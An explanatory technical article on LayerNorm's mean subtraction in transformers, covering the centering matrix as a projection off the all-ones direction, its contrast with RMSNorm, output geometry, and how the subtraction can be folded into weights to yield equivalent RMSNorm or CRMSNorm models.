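# LayerNorm's mean subtraction and the all-ones direction

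## LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the residual stream

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, is a step in many neural networks that keeps the numbers passing through them at a steady scale. It takes a vector, or list of numbers, subtracts their average from each one, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned adjustment. Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, repeat either LayerNorm or a simpler step called RMSNorm at every layer. Subtracting the average removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, ..., 1) and leaves the rest unchanged. RMSNorm omits the subtraction, so it does not remove that part.

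### Vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. Any such vector inside a running network is called an activation vector, and its numbers are called coordinates. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has d = 1,600. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives d = 2,880 for both models.

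The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + a_d b_d. Two nonzero vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, exactly when their dot product is zero. The line through the vector **1** = (1, 1, ..., 1) is called the all-ones direction. The dot product of any vector with **1** is the sum of that vector's coordinates, so a vector is orthogonal to **1** when its coordinates sum to zero, as those of (3, −1, −2) do. Dividing this dot product by d, the number of coordinates, gives their mean.

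A transformer keeps one running vector for each token. Two kinds of layer alternate along the way: attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to the running vector and overwrites nothing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. If h₀ is the vector that represents the token at the start, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in block l, then after L blocks the stream is

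h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + ... + (a_L + m_L).

Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices. To read, a layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of learned weights, so each number it gets is the dot product of the stream vector with one row of that matrix. If every row is orthogonal to some direction, the layer gets no information about the stream's component along that direction. To write, the layer multiplies its result by another matrix, which brings it back to d coordinates, and adds the product to the stream. In an MLP layer, the first multiplication produces a wider vector, typically four times as wide as the stream, and the layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its coordinates before the second multiplication.

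Repeated additions make the residual stream vector long. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and recorded the vectors before and after each normalization step in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. In GPT-2 XL, the average length before normalization was 237 and the largest was 7,186. After the first LayerNorm of each block, the average was 21 and the largest was 37. Normalization therefore keeps the size of a layer's input fairly predictable, however much the earlier layers have added to the stream.

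### Attention scores and softmax

An attention layer has to settle how much each token should draw on each of the others. It uses three matrices to do so. From the vector at position i it computes a query qᵢ, and from the vector at each position j a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, define the attention score of position j for position i as a scaled dot product,

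sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_key,

where d_key is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The score is high when the key points the same way as the query. The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The layer uses these weights to average the value vectors, which gives its output at position i, and another matrix writes that output to the residual stream. In practice, each attention layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Language models that generate text also prevent each position from using information from later ones.

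Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number c to every score multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. For example, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give weights of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Adding the same vector u to every key therefore leaves the weights unchanged, since it adds the same amount, qᵢ · u / √d_key, to all the scores for position i.

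### The two formulas

Let x be an activation vector with coordinates x₁, ..., x_d. LayerNorm first computes the mean and the variance of these coordinates,

μ = (1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ and σ² = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²,

and then outputs

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Subtracting μ from every coordinate is called mean subtraction, or centering. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, with one entry per coordinate, that rescale and shift the result. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all the coordinates of x are equal. PyTorch's *LayerNorm* documentation gives a default ε of 0.00001 and starts every entry of γ at 1 and every entry of β at 0, so an untrained LayerNorm only centers and rescales.

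Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the simpler version. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and subtracts nothing:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ² + ε).

As defined in PyTorch's *RMSNorm* documentation, RMSNorm has a gain but no bias. When the mean of x is zero, the root mean square equals the standard deviation, so RMSNorm and LayerNorm give the same result apart from the bias.

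A small example shows how LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ. Suppose x = (5, 1, 5, 1), with gain 1, bias 0 and negligible ε. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so LayerNorm returns (1, −1, 1, −1). The root mean square is √13, about 3.61, so RMSNorm returns about (1.39, 0.28, 1.39, 0.28). If 10 is added to every coordinate, LayerNorm returns the same output, because the mean also rises by 10 and is subtracted. RMSNorm now returns about (1.14, 0.84, 1.14, 0.84), which is much closer to **1** than its previous output.

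Both methods are widely used. According to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), GPT-2, BERT, OPT and BLOOM use LayerNorm, while LLaMA, Qwen2 and T5 use RMSNorm. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use RMSNorm.

LayerNorm takes its mean over the coordinates of a single vector, not over data as readers who know statistics may expect. Batch normalization (BatchNorm), the 2015 method that LayerNorm adapts, does average over data. In a table with one row for each training example and one column for each coordinate, BatchNorm takes a mean and a variance down each column, while LayerNorm takes them along each row. BatchNorm's column means form a vector that can point in any direction, and after training the network subtracts that same vector from every input. LayerNorm subtracts a different vector from each input, but always a multiple of **1**.

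### Pre-norm and post-norm

Where the normalization sits relative to the stream decides what the mean subtraction acts on. Let x be the stream vector and F an attention or MLP layer. The original transformer of 2017 used the post-norm arrangement, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition:

x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x)).

A pre-norm transformer normalizes only what the layer reads:

x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x)).

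In the pre-norm case, the stream keeps its mean throughout, and each layer takes a centered copy as input. One more normalization follows the last layer, just before the model computes its prediction. The 12-layer GPT-2 therefore has 25 LayerNorms, two in each block and one at the end. In the post-norm case, the centered vector replaces the stream, although the gain and bias can immediately give it a nonzero mean again.

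Researchers moved the normalization to make transformers easier to train, for reasons unrelated to the mean in particular. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that a freshly initialized post-norm transformer has large expected gradients near the output, which makes training unstable at a high learning rate. Practitioners had dealt with this by starting at a tiny learning rate and raising it slowly, which is called warm-up. Without warm-up, a post-norm German-to-English translation model had a BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, of 8.45 instead of about 34. Pre-norm models trained without warm-up reached results comparable to the baselines.

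Pre-norm has since become the more common choice in large models; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives GPT-3 and PaLM as examples. But pre-norm doesn't limit the size of the residual stream, so activations can grow exponentially with depth. *Peri-LN* (2025) studies an arrangement that tries to limit this growth by normalizing a layer's output as well as its input.

### Where the mean subtraction came from

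Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced LayerNorm in *Layer Normalization* (2016), a year before the transformer. They wanted the faster training that BatchNorm offered without its dependence on a batch of examples. BatchNorm's statistics become unreliable when the batch is small. They are also awkward for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time with the same weights. Such a network would need separate statistics for every time step, and would have none for the last steps of a test sequence longer than any in training. LayerNorm computes its statistics from a single example, which avoids both problems and allows the same computation in training and in use.

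LayerNorm improved training in Ba and colleagues' experiments. In a model that matches images with captions, for example, it cut the time to the best validation result to 60% of the baseline's. But they always compared the complete method with no normalization or with BatchNorm, and never tested the division without the subtraction.

Gupta and colleagues write that the literature, including the 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, seems to contain no justification for subtracting the mean. This is nearly right, though Ba and colleagues do give a reason for fixing the mean and variance together. They observe that a change in one layer's output tends to cause highly correlated changes in the inputs to the next layer, which then has to keep adjusting. This problem was then known as covariate shift, and holding the mean and variance of those inputs fixed should reduce it. Their reasoning could be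 read as a case for the subtraction itself, since a rise common to all the inputs is one kind of correlated change and centering cancels it exactly, but they don't make that argument. In a later remark on fully connected layers, they again treat the two operations as a pair, saying that re-centering and rescaling work well because the units make similar contributions to the prediction.

The nearest thing to a separate treatment of mean subtraction is a result about invariance. Ba and colleagues applied LayerNorm to Wh, the product of a weight matrix W and the previous layer's activations h. Adding the same row c to every row of W shifts every coordinate of Wh by c · h. Mean subtraction removes this shift, so the output does not change. This invariance comes from centering alone, and BatchNorm lacks it. The paper proves the invariance but does not argue that it benefits a network. It also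 notes that the invariance fails if the normalization comes before the weights. A pre-norm transformer uses that order for the matrices that read from the residual stream. The invariance still holds for the matrices that write to the stream, because adding a common row to one of them shifts the stream along **1**, and every later LayerNorm removes that shift before anything reads it.

Transformers therefore acquired mean subtraction as one of the two steps in LayerNorm, which worked well as a whole. Much of the later interest in mean subtraction came from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activations represent. Researchers want to know whether any direction in the residual stream is special, because the answer affects where they should look for meaningful features. Elhage and colleagues argued that the stream's coordinates should have no special significance, because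 if you rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes the same function. They left LayerNorm out of most of that analysis, commenting in an appendix that subtracting the average "just zeros out a single dimension". The argument does not quite hold with mean subtraction included, since a rotation generally moves **1** to another direction while LayerNorm still removes the original one. Fifteen months later, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) called LayerNorm the one notable operation in a standard transformer's forward pass that depends on the choice of coordinates. Its formula singles out the all-ones direction whatever the training data contain, but this leaves open whether a trained network treats that direction as special in any other way.

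## Why subtracting the mean is a projection

Mean subtraction is a linear operation, so a matrix can perform it. Treat vectors as columns, and let **1**ᵀ be the all-ones vector written as a row, so that the mean is μ = (1/d)**1**ᵀx. Substituting this into the subtraction gives

x − μ**1** = x − (1/d)**1**(**1**ᵀx) = (I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ)x = Px.

Statisticians call P = I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ the centering matrix, where I is the identity matrix and **11**ᵀ is the d × d matrix whose entries are all 1. The diagonal entries of P are 1 − 1/d, and all the others are −1/d.

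For d = 4, the vector x = (5, 1, 3, −1) has mean 2. P has 3/4 on its diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, so the first coordinate of Px is (3/4) · 5 − (1/4) · (1 + 3 − 1) = 3, the same as 5 − 2. The centered vector is Px = (3, −1, 1, −3), and its coordinates sum to zero.

### Properties of the centering matrix

P is symmetric, because I and **11**ᵀ are. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Since **1**ᵀ**1** = d,

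PP = I − (2/d)**11**ᵀ + (1/d²)**1**(**1**ᵀ**1**)**1**ᵀ = I − (2/d)**11**ᵀ + (1/d)**11**ᵀ = P.

After the first subtraction the mean is zero, so subtracting it again changes nothing. P sends the all-ones vector to zero, because P**1** = **1** − (1/d)**1**(**1**ᵀ**1**) = **1** − **1** = 0. If the coordinates of a vector v already sum to zero, then **1**ᵀv = 0 and Pv = v.

A symmetric matrix with PP = P is an orthogonal projection. It splits every vector into two parts at right angles, keeps one and deletes the other. For P, the part that stays is Px, which lies in the mean-zero subspace, the (d − 1)-dimensional set of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The part that goes is μ**1**. Writing ‖x‖ for the length of x, Pythagoras's theorem gives

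‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + dμ²,

which for the example is 36 = 20 + 16. The deleted part (2, 2, 2, 2) therefore has length 4, while x has length 6. Gupta and colleagues express the deleted length through the angle θ between x and **1**, as ‖x‖ cos θ. In the example θ is about 48°. At 90° there would be nothing to delete.

Mean subtraction changed all four coordinates of x, but only one dimension has gone. A different set of axes makes this easier to see. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) uses an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths and angles, whose last column is **1**/√d. For d = 4, suitable axes are

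½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1) and ½(1, 1, 1, 1).

Along these directions, x has coordinates (2, 4, 0, 4) and Px has coordinates (2, 4, 0, 0). Mean subtraction sets the last coordinate to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) construct P in much the same way in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. They switch to a basis that includes **1**, drop the component along **1**, and switch back. They also note that an ordinary linear layer placed before the normalization could perform the same projection.

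### Dividing by the standard deviation

The variance is the average squared coordinate of Px, so σ² = ‖Px‖²/d and ‖Px‖ = √d · σ. Dividing by σ therefore gives every centered vector the same length, √d. Leaving aside the gain, the bias and the small constant ε, LayerNorm is

y = Px/σ = √d · Px/‖Px‖.

In the example, σ² = 20/4 = 5, and y is about (1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34). Its length is 2, which is √4.

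All possible outputs y thus lie on a sphere of radius √d inside the mean-zero subspace. The subspace has d − 1 dimensions and fixing the length removes one more, so the sphere is (d − 2)-dimensional. For d = 4 it is the surface of an ordinary ball. For d = 3 it is a circle, the intersection of a sphere and a plane through the origin. For d = 2 only the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) remain, so the output shows only which coordinate was larger. Xiong and colleagues place the outputs on the (d − 1)-dimensional sphere of radius √d in the full space. This is true, but centering further confines them to a cross-section of that sphere with one fewer dimension.

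### Inputs that share an output

Adding 10 to every coordinate of x gives (15, 11, 13, 9), which has the same centered vector and so the same output. Doubling x gives (10, 2, 6, −2), whose centered vector and standard deviation are both twice as large, so the output does not change. Multiplying x by −1 reverses the sign of the output.

The general rule follows from writing the input as x = αv + b**1**, where v is a mean-zero vector of length 1. Centering removes b**1**, and dividing by σ removes the size of α but keeps its sign. The output is √d · v if α is positive and −√d · v if α is negative. Brody and colleagues describe LayerNorm geometrically as mapping each plane that contains the all-ones direction to two points. The line through **1** cuts the plane into two halves. All inputs in one half give the same output, and no other input gives it. If two inputs have the same Px/σ, their centered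 vectors are positive multiples of each other, so the inputs differ only by a positive factor and a multiple of **1**.

When x is a multiple of the all-ones vector, as in (3, 3, 3, 3), Px and σ are both zero, so the formula would be undefined without ε. With ε, the normalized vector is zero and LayerNorm outputs just the bias.

For other inputs, ε makes the output shorter than √d. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, includes ε in the LayerNorm formula, which implies that the output's length is √d · σ/√(σ² + ε). With PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001, the example's output has length 1.999998 instead of 2. The effect is large only near the all-ones line. For (3.01, 3, 3, 3), the length is about 1.62. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, measured the lengths of normalized vectors in two trained models with this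 value of ε. The lengths clustered just below the maximum, more tightly in the model with d = 4,096 than in the one with d = 64.

ε also changes which inputs share an output. Doubling x slightly lengthens the output, so in exact arithmetic the output's length determines σ. Adding a multiple of **1** still has no effect, because centering removes it before ε enters. The inputs that share an output therefore form a line parallel to **1** instead of half a plane. In practice, rounding often erases the difference in length.

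### What the gain and bias do to the output

LayerNorm's final output, including the gain γ and the bias β, is z = Γy + β, where Γ is the diagonal matrix whose diagonal is γ.

Unless all the gains are equal, the gain tilts the subspace that holds the outputs. The coordinates of y sum to zero, but those of Γy generally do not. What sums to zero is Γy with each coordinate divided by its gain, so Γy is orthogonal to

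(1/γ₁, 1/γ₂, ..., 1/γ_d).

Suppose γ = (2, 1, 1, 1). The example's output becomes about (2.68, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34), which has mean 0.34. This vector is no longer orthogonal to **1**, but it is orthogonal to (½, 1, 1, 1). The bias then adds the same vector β to every output, so the outputs generally lie on a surface that is no longer centered on the origin.

Riechers also treats the case in which some gains are zero, so their reciprocals do not exist. Before the bias is added, the outputs are then orthogonal to each coordinate axis whose gain is zero. If only one gain is zero, the outputs still lack just one dimension, but the missing direction is now that gain's coordinate axis.

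Unequal gains also stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, state that every output satisfies

(z − β)ᵀΓ⁻²(z − β) = d,

which is the equation of an ellipsoid centered on β. It holds when no gain is zero and ε is negligible, but it expresses only the fixed length of y. Centering adds the condition that the numbers (zᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ sum to zero, which confines the outputs to a flat slice through the ellipsoid's center. The slice is itself an ellipsoid with one dimension fewer.

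The full ellipsoid's axes line up with the coordinate axes, but the slice's axes generally do not. Riechers shows that the slice's semi-axes have lengths √(dλ), where λ runs over the nonzero eigenvalues of PΓ²P. For γ = (2, 1, 1, 1) these eigenvalues are 3.25, 1 and 1, so the semi-axes have lengths of about 3.61, 2 and 2. The longest points along (6, −1, −1, −1). The gain of 2 does not double the radius in any direction, because the first coordinate axis does not lie in the mean-zero subspace.

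This geometry is accurate enough in trained models to be useful. A language model multiplies its last normalized vector by a matrix to score every possible next token, so the scores also lie on an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues measured the distance from outputs of four open-weight models to each model's ellipsoid. Every output was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. In a separate test on a small model that ends in a LayerNorm, they fitted an ellipsoid to the outputs alone and accurately recovered the final layer's bias and stretching factors. The recovered stretching factors were slightly too small, as expected from the effect of ε.

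### What LayerNorm deletes from its input

The direction missing from the output, (1/γ₁, ..., 1/γ_d), varies between LayerNorms because each learns its own gain. The direction LayerNorm removes from its input is always **1**, because it applies P before any learned parameter. Since P**1** = 0, ΓP**1** = 0 for any gain.

In a pre-norm transformer, every layer reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, so every layer loses the stream's component along **1**, even though the LayerNorms have different gains. In a post-norm transformer, a LayerNorm's gain and bias can give the stream a new mean, like the 0.34 above. The next layer reads the stream directly, so this mean reaches it. The following LayerNorm then removes the mean, along with anything the layer added along **1**.

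### Small changes to the input

The all-ones direction is not the only one along which a small change leaves the output alone. Suppose x changes by a small vector δ. The centered vector changes by Pδ, and σ changes by (Px) · δ/(dσ). Combining the two effects gives the Jacobian, the matrix that turns a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, derive it in full, without ε:

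J = (1/σ) Γ (I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ − (1/d)yyᵀ).

The vectors **1** and y are orthogonal, and both have length √d. The bracket is therefore another orthogonal projection, which removes the components of δ along **1** and y and keeps the remaining d − 2 dimensions. Since y points in the same direction as the centered input Px, a change along y only rescales Px, and dividing by σ cancels the rescaling.

In the example, with gain 1, adding either 0.1 · (1, 1, 1, 1) or 0.1 · (3, −1, 1, −3) to x does not change the output. Adding 0.1 · (1, −1, −1, 1), which is orthogonal to both, changes the output by about 0.045 · (1, −1, −1, 1).

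Adding any multiple of the all-ones vector **1** leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged at every input. Adding a small multiple of (3, −1, 1, −3) also has no effect at x = (5, 1, 3, −1), but at x = (1, −1, −1, 1), adding 0.1 · (3, −1, 1, −3) changes the output by about that same vector. A feature that a model writes along (3, −1, 1, −3) can therefore generally be read from the output, but one written along **1** never can.

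Again, only the deletion of **1** is exact. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the Jacobian with ε included. The term that removes the centered input Px has a factor of σ²/(σ² + ε), which is slightly less than 1, while the term that removes **1** has no such factor. LayerNorm therefore still responds weakly along Px. In the example, this response is about two millionths of the response in the other mean-zero directions.

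The Jacobian also matters for training, which adjusts a network by following the gradient of its loss, a measure of its error. The transpose of J carries this gradient back through LayerNorm. The gradient that reaches x is orthogonal to **1**, so its coordinates sum to zero and it provides no signal through that LayerNorm to raise or lower the mean of x. Trochelmann and colleagues were interested in the factor 1/σ, which shrinks gradients when the standard deviation is large. This is a problem in post-norm transformers because every gradient has to pass through each LayerNorm in turn.

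### Whether LayerNorm is irreversible

Gupta and colleagues call LayerNorm irreversible, unlike BatchNorm, meaning that its learned gain and bias cannot restore what it removes. Their argument compares the number of statistics with the number of learned parameters. BatchNorm computes a mean and a variance for each of the d coordinates, and its 2d parameters can undo these 2d statistics. LayerNorm also has 2d parameters, but it computes two statistics for each vector. A language model normalizes far more than d vectors, so the parameters cannot restore all of the statistics.

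LayerNorm is irreversible because it maps many inputs to one output. Comparing the number of statistics with the number of parameters does not establish this. Suppose a network only ever normalized the two vectors (5, 1, 3, −1) and (15, 11, 13, 9). There would be four statistics and eight parameters, which should be enough by that count. But both vectors have the same normalized output, so any choice of gain and bias gives them the same final output. No function of that output can recover the original vector, however many parameters it has.

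BatchNorm was built to avoid this. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) objected that earlier methods that computed statistics from a single example discard the absolute scale of the activations. They added the gain and bias so that the network could recover the original activations by learning a gain equal to the standard deviation and a bias equal to the mean. Since the mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) treats them as ordinary weights. BatchNorm then scales and shifts each coordinate by fixed amounts, which can be undone whenever the gain is not zero.

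During training the contrast is weaker, because BatchNorm takes its statistics from the current batch. If one coordinate has the values 1 and 3 in a batch of two examples, BatchNorm turns them into −1 and 1, and it would turn 11 and 13 into the same values. *A theoretical framework for deep locally connected ReLU network* (2018) shows that the gradient passing back through BatchNorm loses its components along an all-ones vector and along the activations, just as with LayerNorm, though these vectors have one entry per example in the batch rather than per coordinate. So Gupta and colleagues' contrast holds for a trained network in use, but BatchNorm in training also maps many inputs to one output.

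The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer keeps both its mean and its scale, but only the scale affects later layers. An MLP layer receives the same normalized vector for x and 2x, so it writes the same output, say w = (1, −1, −1, 1). The next LayerNorm then returns about (1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82) for x + w and (1.53, −0.65, 0.22, −1.09) for 2x + w, because adding w changes the direction of a longer vector less. Starting from x + 10 · **1** gives exactly the same result as starting from x, at this LayerNorm and at every later one.

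Although steps such as LayerNorm are many-to-one, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors in a standard language model. The proof assumes random starting weights and smooth components, including a LayerNorm with ε above zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and two of them collide only for exceptional settings of the weights. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the vectors at a given layer. Anyone with the model can run the recovered prompt and compute every mean that LayerNorm subtracted, although inverting LayerNorm alone could not recover those means from the normalized vectors.

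## How many dimensions of the residual stream remain usable

In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream has d dimensions, but the layers can use only d − 1 of them. The attention, MLP and output layers all read the stream through a LayerNorm, which removes the component along **1**.

The layers can still write along **1**, and the stream carries what they write. Let xₗ be the stream before layer l, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Let Fₗ(xₗ) be what the layer writes, where Fₗ includes the LayerNorm at the layer's input. That LayerNorm depends on xₗ only through Pxₗ, so Fₗ(xₗ) = Fₗ(Pxₗ). The update xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ) then splits into an equation for the centered stream and an equation for its mean:

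Pxₗ₊₁ = Pxₗ + PFₗ(Pxₗ)

μₗ₊₁ = μₗ + (1/d)**1**ᵀFₗ(Pxₗ).

The mean does not appear in the equation for the centered stream, so it has no effect on what any layer does. Each layer can still change the mean, and these changes accumulate until the final LayerNorm subtracts the mean at the end of the network. An attention layer also takes information from other tokens' streams, but it reads them through the same LayerNorm, so their means don't affect its output either.

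GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms make only one dimension of the residual stream unusable, because they all delete the same direction. If each deleted a different direction, other layers could still read a component that one LayerNorm had deleted, so the stream as a whole would lose nothing. One dimension is a large share of the stream only in very small models. It is 12.5% in a toy model with d = 8, 0.13% in the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768, and 0.06% in GPT-2 XL.

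A direction that a layer's weights map to zero can still affect the layer's output by changing the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes entropy neurons, MLP neurons that write vectors the output matrix maps to zero. They lengthen the residual stream before the final LayerNorm, which then divides by a larger standard deviation. This shrinks the other components and so regulates the model's confidence. A component along **1** can't do this, because LayerNorm removes it before computing the standard deviation.

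### Moving the subtraction into the weights

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* how to remove the unread component from a pre-norm transformer without changing the model's output. They center the weights that write to the stream instead of centering the stream each time a layer reads it. Moving a linear step into neighboring weights is called folding.

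Suppose a layer writes Wh + b, where h is the result of its internal computation. Since P is linear,

P(Wh + b) = (PW)h + Pb.

A layer with weights PW and bias Pb therefore writes the centered version of the original output. PW is W with each column's mean subtracted from that column.

For example, let W have the columns (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 2), and let b = (0, 0, 0, 4) and h = (2, 1). The layer writes (7, 4, 3, 6), whose mean is 5, so its centered output is (2, −1, −2, 1). Centering the weights instead gives the columns (2, 0, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1, 0) and the bias (−1, −1, −1, 3). With these, the layer writes

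2 · (2, 0, −1, −1) + (−1, 0, 1, 0) + (−1, −1, −1, 3) = (2, −1, −2, 1),

and nothing remains to subtract.

To convert a whole model, Jiang and colleagues center the token and position embeddings, which form the stream's starting value, and the output matrix and bias of every attention and MLP layer. The stream then starts with mean zero and receives only mean-zero vectors, so at every point it equals P times the original stream. For a mean-zero vector, LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number, even with ε included. Replacing every LayerNorm with RMSNorm therefore leaves each layer's input and the model's output unchanged.

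LayerNorm's learned bias needs separate treatment, because standard RMSNorm has none. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix A and adds a bias c, then

A(Γy + β) + c = (AΓ)y + (Aβ + c),

so the next layer's weights can absorb both the gain and the bias. Another complication arises in models such as GPT-2 that use one table both to embed tokens and to score them at the output. The output layer needs the original table, so the centered one has to be a separate copy.

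The conversion also works in reverse. Once LayerNorm is restored, adding the same row vector to every row of a writing matrix again has no effect, so one number in each column is redundant. These redundant numbers make up 1/d of the matrix, the same as the fraction of the stream that no layer can read.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equivalence extends to training if the optimizer keeps updating the original weights and the network computes with centered copies. They trained the smallest GPT-2 and a small vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier, in both forms and got closely matching training curves. In practice, rounding leaves the stream's mean slightly off zero, but this did not affect the accuracy of a large pretrained ViT that they converted.

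Folding also makes Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument exact. RMSNorm divides by a number that depends only on a vector's length, so once the neighboring weights have absorbed the mean subtraction and the gain, the model no longer depends on the choice of axes for the stream. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this in *GLF-Q* to compress vision transformers to 3 or 4 bits per number. A few coordinates of the stream have very large values, which makes such coarse rounding inaccurate. After folding the mean subtraction into the preceding weights, a step they credit to the earlier method SliceGPT, they rotate the stream to spread the large values over many coordinates. They build the rotation into the weights beforehand, so it adds no computation at run time.

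### Storing the stream in d − 1 numbers

After the conversion the stream still has d coordinates, but they sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. Jiang and colleagues drop the last coordinate and recover it when they need it as

x_d = −(x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_{d−1}).

Their compressed RMSNorm, or CRMSNorm, takes the d − 1 stored numbers and divides them by the root mean square of the full vector:

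CRMSNorm(x) = x / √((Σᵢ xᵢ² + (Σᵢ xᵢ)²)/d + ε),

where both sums run from 1 to d − 1. The squared sum supplies the contribution of the missing coordinate.

The centered vector (3, −1, 1, −3) becomes (3, −1, 1). These numbers sum to 3, so the missing coordinate is −3. The squares of the stored numbers sum to 11 and the missing coordinate adds 9, so the root mean square is √(20/4) = √5. CRMSNorm returns about (1.34, −0.45, 0.45), the first three coordinates of LayerNorm's output.

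The layers need smaller matrices to match. A writing matrix loses its last row, since the model no longer stores that coordinate. For a reading matrix, Jiang and colleagues subtract the last column from every column. This doesn't change the result for any mean-zero input, and it makes the last column zero, so they can drop it. For example, the row (1, 2, 0, 1) gives −2 when applied to (3, −1, 1, −3). Subtracting the last entry turns the row into (0, 1, −1, 0), and the shortened row (0, 1, −1) also gives −2 when applied to (3, −1, 1).

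CRMSNorm needs its extra term because dropping a coordinate changes a vector's length. Ordinary RMSNorm is enough if the stream uses coordinates along d − 1 orthogonal axes of length 1 in the mean-zero subspace. With the four axes given earlier for d = 4, the vector (5, 1, 3, −1) has coordinates (2, 4, 0, 4), where the last is its component along **1**. Without that component, the vector (2, 4, 0) has the same length as the centered vector, √20. The only other differences are a constant factor of √(d/(d − 1)), which the next weights can absorb, and the same adjustment to ε. A pre-norm LayerNorm transformer with a stream of width d therefore computes the same function as an RMSNorm transformer with a stream of width d − 1.

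The narrower stream doesn't always save time. GPUs are often slower with an odd width such as 1,023 than with 1,024. Where this happened, Jiang and colleagues padded the vectors with a zero, and the compressed models then ran slower than the full-width RMSNorm ones. Where the hardware handled the odd width efficiently, compression cut the running time by as much as 10%. For training, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the width at d and using CRMSNorm, which gives a model equivalent to a LayerNorm model of width d + 1.

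### Which networks allow the folding

Outside pre-norm transformers, it is less obvious which weights to center. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a general test based on the column-centered constraint, which requires the entries in each column of a layer's weight matrix W to sum to zero. The layer's outputs then have mean zero for every input. Centering the columns enforces the constraint, as in Jiang and colleagues' construction. A LayerNorm is foldable if such constraints guarantee that its input has mean zero, so RMSNorm can replace it.

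To test whether a LayerNorm can be folded, the method traces its input backward through the network, building what the paper calls a zero-mean graph. The trace stops at any linear layer, because centering that layer's weights guarantees a mean of zero, and at any operation whose output always has mean zero. It continues through multiplication by a single number, which preserves a zero mean, and follows every branch of an addition. If it reaches anything else, such as a ReLU or a softmax, the LayerNorm can't be folded as it stands. Otherwise it can be folded, provided the centered vectors reach other layers only through a LayerNorm. Without this condition, another layer might use the mean that folding removes.

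The results depend heavily on how one treats the embeddings. The method does not count an embedding table as a linear layer. In most pre-norm transformers, the trace from every LayerNorm leads back to the embeddings, and adding one explicit centering step after the embeddings makes all the LayerNorms foldable.

| Model | LayerNorms | Foldable as they stand | Foldable with added centering |
|---|---|---|---|
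| GPT-2 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| ViT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Phi | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| OPT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| BERT | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| VMamba | 51 | 0 | 36 |

The zeros for GPT-2 and OPT are less serious than they look. Looking up a token's embedding is linear, because it is equivalent to multiplying the embedding table by a vector with a single 1. Jiang and colleagues can therefore center the embedding tables once in advance, with no extra step when the model runs. VMamba, an image model that is not a transformer, is the only model listed that keeps some of its LayerNorms.

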